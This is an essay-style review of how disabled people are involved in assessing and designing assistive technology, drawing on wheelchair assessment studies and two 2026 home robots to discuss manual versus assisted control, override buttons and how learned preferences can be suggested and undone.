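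"Involvement" is also hard to study because assessments differ so much. In *Perspectives of Multidisciplinary Professional Teams during Assessment Processes for ATD Selection*, Suzurikawa, Sawada and colleagues (2021) sent the same man, who had a spinal cord injury, to two public centres in Japan as a test client. Each team spent about two hours with him, and both recommended a power wheelchair with a joystick, powered tilt and a reclining back. One team specified the seat in detail, while the other left it to the supplier. Only 114 of the 760 pieces of information they collected about him and the wheelchair were the same. Half of the 760 had no place on the official forms, so a researcher who read only the paperwork would have missed much of what he and the staff discussed.

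The Danish researcher Åse Brandt studied people applying for simple devices and concluded that many would not have received a suitable one without a user-centred interview. The interview also uncovered needs that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But the study did not show that people ended up better off than they would have after a minimal assessment.

People may learn more from trying a device at home than from any interview. In *Stakeholder consensus for decision making in eye-gaze control technology*, a panel considering devices for people with cerebral palsy wanted trials long enough for the person to practise and reach their own goals, but could not agree on a length because people learn at different speeds. *You have to argue the right way*, a focus-group study, recommends long-term testing before delivery, as well as guarantees and a complaints system. A right to return the device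 gives users some power even if a clinician listens to their opinion and then ignores it.

Long trials would also make abandonment rates understate how often devices fail their users. Someone who returns a device after a month's trial is never counted as having obtained it, so the rate leaves out that failure. That person still lacks a suitable device, although the clinic can lend the rejected one to someone else.

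### Designing a device

Designers often involve users by asking about their requirements. In *Assistive Technology in Multiple Sclerosis Patients* (Korchut, Petit and colleagues, 2022), 176 people with multiple sclerosis and 131 medical staff completed surveys about a home robot and gave safety functions a high priority. The researchers used materials from a project on a robot for people with mild cognitive impairment, which means much of the thinking about the robot came before these patients gave their views. Surveys can help designers decide what to build first, but they are a poor way to find out whether people would prefer a different machine.

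Some methods of working out what a device should do hardly involve the user. *Identification of clinically related requirements of a novel assistive device* lists reviews of medical records alongside interviews and questionnaires. A record may include how far someone can move their arm but not what they want to reach.

Involvement becomes tokenism when a disabled person's presence makes a project look inclusive but the person has no power to change it. For example, a team might invite a wheelchair user to comment after it has already chosen the robot, the task and the budget. It might also treat one enthusiastic volunteer as representative of everyone with the same diagnosis. One way to detect tokenism is to ask what the team changed or dropped because of what the person said.

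Unpaid consultation limits who can advise on a device's design. Engineers are paid to attend meetings, while a disabled adviser may have to arrange accessible transport and pay a carer to come along. Those who can afford this may not have the problems that most users have. Paying advisers lets more people take part, but it doesn't give them authority over the design. A written agreement could do that by stating which decisions they share and what credit they receive.

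*Beyond Cybathlon* (Scheidemann, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot with an arm, prepared for an international competition in assistive technology. Its operator, Samuel Kunz, drives his wheelchair with his wrist and controls the robot with a joystick in front of his mouth, partly by blowing and sucking. The robot can move in nine directions, far more than the joystick can handle at once. Over several months, the team used his feedback to work out which movements he needed most and made those the easiest to reach. They did not change his wheelchair controls, so that the robot would not limit his mobility.

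At a practice event, Kunz spent about a quarter of his time moving the robot into position. The team then automated much of that work, and his total time on the same four tasks fell from 6 minutes 34 seconds to 4 minutes 52 seconds. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since he trained for about 40 hours before the final. Scheidemann and colleagues acknowledge that controls developed with one expert may not suit other people. Kunz's role was also narrower than a researcher's. The paper names him as the operator, but its five authors all work at the laboratory.

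The second robot has wheels, and its user controls it with muscle signals from his forearms. In Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, a 39-year-old man told the team that he could not judge how far the gripper was from objects, so they added a depth view from the robot's wrist and a wide-angle camera. He also asked for the robot to hold his tablet so that he could photograph his aquarium, a task that a standard list of daily activities would probably omit.

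These are real improvements, but neither team built a second robot without the user's advice for comparison. Larger projects have the same problem. Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, involved users in designing a small social robot that guides anxious students through therapy exercises. It scored 79 out of 100 for usability among 103 people in a laboratory and 87.5 among four who had it at home for six weeks. Both groups still wanted better speech recognition and closer coordination between the robot and its website. The scores are good, but they don't show how much the users' advice contributed or whether anyone would keep the robot for a year.

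Research on therapy equipment has a similar gap. *Factors Influencing Adoption and Sustained Use of Rehabilitation Technologies* (Olsen, Lim and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 articles and found that most examined why people start using a technology rather than why they continue.

### Control at home

Control over even small daily tasks can matter a great deal. In six Brazilian homes, Sime and colleagues installed a system that let people with severe motor disabilities work a television, fan, radio or lights with their eyes. Two people never used it during the week of the study. The other four rated their performance on the tasks they cared about at an average of 3.1 out of 10 beforehand and 8.4 afterwards. One man was pleased that he no longer had to ask somebody to change the channel.

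He and the others still needed somebody to start the computer, position it and calibrate the eye-tracker. Users also reported tiredness or mild headaches. Ding (2025) likewise lists setup and carer involvement among the remaining barriers to smart-home technology for people with complex physical disabilities. A system can therefore let someone control the television while they still depend on another person to set the system up.

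Robots give users more to decide, including how much the machine should do by itself. Dennler and colleagues cite research in which people valued keeping control over physical help and felt that a fully autonomous system reduced their agency. Personalisation improved users' opinions of robots that feed people, reach for objects or hand objects over. But someone who wants a robot to know their habits may not want it to act on that knowledge without being asked.

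Both of the 2026 robots could share the work with their users, which allows a closer look at user control. Yang and colleagues recorded muscle signals from two men with quadriplegia, but only the 39-year-old, who had been paralysed for 19 years, drove the robot at home. When he tried to move his wrists, fabric sleeves with 128 electrodes on each forearm picked up faint muscle signals, which software translated into commands for the robot. He used it for 12 days, the first five of which were spent adjusting the system.

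He completed 11 tasks, such as drinking from a cup, wiping a table and fetching a can from the kitchen, and each took about 2 to 12.5 minutes in the final week. He controlled every movement in manual mode, while in the assisted modes he could name an object for the robot to line up with or a room for it to drive to. Fetching the can took 738 seconds on his one manual attempt and averaged 517 seconds on two assisted ones. By the last day, drinking from the cup was faster with assistance, for a similar workload, and he rated assistance as more usable.

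For objects close to him, manual control was sometimes just as quick. When he asked for help with a cup's lid, the assisted attempt took 75 seconds longer than the manual one, partly because the robot mistook the cup for the lid. He learned to place objects where the camera could see them and to give more exact names, such as "cup with lid". This made the assistance work better, but it was a new skill to learn.

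Kunz used the four-legged robot at home for seven tasks, three times each. He chose the two manual tasks himself. In the other five, he told the robot where to go, it walked there, and he then took control to handle the object. The table gives his median ratings on scales of 1 to 7. For mental demand, 1 is the lowest. In the last column, 1 means a strong preference for the robot, 4 means no preference, and 7 means a strong preference for a human helper.

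| Task | Control | Successful runs | Average time | Mental demand | Robot or human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour water and add a straw | Manual | 3 of 3 | 133 s | 4 | 4 |
| Plug in the wheelchair | Manual | 3 of 3 | 35 s | 4 | 4 |
| Fetch a snack | Assisted | 2 of 3 | 89 s | 2 | 3 |
| Fetch a drink | Assisted | 3 of 3 | 97 s | 2 | 3 |
| Throw away a tissue | Assisted | 3 of 3 | 126 s | 2 | 3 |
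| Warm up food | Assisted | 2 of 3 | 253 s | 3 | 4 |
| Turn off a lamp | Assisted | 3 of 3 | 75 s | 2 | 3 |

Scheidemann and colleagues conclude that automation reduces mental load. That is likely, but the manual tasks were also fiddlier, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference came from automation and how much from the tasks. Yang and colleagues' comparison is fairer because their user did the same tasks both ways, though only a few times. Kunz also gave his ratings aloud to one of the robot's developers, and may not have wanted to be harsh.

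Both men had researchers at hand, and neither study lasted long enough to show whether the men would have kept their robots. Neither robot learned its user's preferences. Yang and colleagues' software learned to recognise the man's muscle signals, but not how he likes his drink served.

### Why the same person may want both

People may choose slower manual control because they can see a mistake coming and correct it. An automated robot that misunderstands a request may walk to the wrong object before its user can tell something is wrong. One of Kunz's two failed runs happened this way, after the voice system misheard him. Scheidemann and colleagues point out that he could still have taken over and finished the task manually. Without manual control, he would have had to wait for help.

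People can also want a device so that they can do something themselves. Someone who plugs in their own wheelchair doesn't have to wait for a carer or thank one. Kunz rated plugging in his wheelchair as more effortful than pouring water, yet he was entirely satisfied with how long it took. A designer who treated all effort as something to reduce might automate the part he enjoyed. For other people or other tasks, the effort is merely tedious.

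Manual control depends on the user's signals, so it becomes less reliable when the user is tired and has the least energy to correct errors. The man with the muscle sensors had not slept the night before one session, and he appeared to miss several cues while the team was recording his signals. Even on good days, the software needed retraining about twice a day, usually because a sleeve had slipped, and the daily training took around half an hour. A user might sensibly control the robot manually in the morning and ask it to fetch everything in the evening.

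A robot that learned one average level of autonomy for this person would provide the wrong level at both times of day. Letting the user switch between manual and assisted control is simpler than having the robot predict when they are tired, provided that switching takes little effort. The user in Yang and colleagues' study could ask for assistance by voice.

### Sharing control without losing it

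Assistance need not mean handing the whole task over. In Yang and colleagues' room navigation, a planner works out a route, but the robot drives only while the user signals a movement. If he signals forward, it follows the route. If he signals backward, it reverses and ignores the planner. For turning, the rule is

turn = user's turn, if the user and the planner disagree about the direction

turn = user's turn + planner's turn, otherwise

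Suppose the planner contributes a left turn of 0.2 and the user signals a left turn of 0.5. The robot turns left at 0.7. If he signals a right turn of 0.5 instead, the robot turns right at 0.5, as though there were no planner. When he relaxes, the robot stops. He can therefore overrule the robot by steering differently, without a special command.

Either Kunz or the software controls his robot at any given time. At home, a button under his chin cancelled whatever the robot was doing. In one competition run, however, he switched to manual control before a robot had reached its position. The automation failed completely, and he had to steer two robots himself for the rest of the run. An override gives users little control if they are afraid to use it, so designers should test what happens when people use it at the wrong moment.

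Settings that users customise themselves are easy to see and change back but take effort, while learned settings save effort but may change without the user noticing. As a compromise, the system can learn preferences in the background and suggest changes instead of making them.

The woman whose robot feeds her two mouthfuls a minute might often pause it at dinner but never at lunch. The robot could then suggest a slower pace for dinner and show her the pauses that led it to do so. She could accept with one press of a switch or refuse with another, and if she did nothing, the pace should stay the same. One suggestion a week would mean only 52 short answers a year, although she would still have to read or listen to each suggestion.

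Undoing a learned change is harder than restoring a setting. If the robot goes back to the old pace but keeps the estimate of her preferences that led to the change, it will make the same suggestion the following week. It also needs to count her refusal as evidence. She should be able to delete misleading evidence too, such as the pauses from a week when she had a sore throat. A system that stores her individual answers can drop the misleading ones and recalculate its estimate from the rest. This is much harder with a large neural network that has been trained on them, so a designer who wants an undo button that removes their influence may have to choose a simpler model.

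Some effects cannot be undone. If a faster pace makes her choke, it is too late to restore the old one. The robot should therefore suggest only changes within limits she and her clinician have already agreed on, and try each change for one meal. The next meal should start at the old pace unless she confirms the change after trying it.
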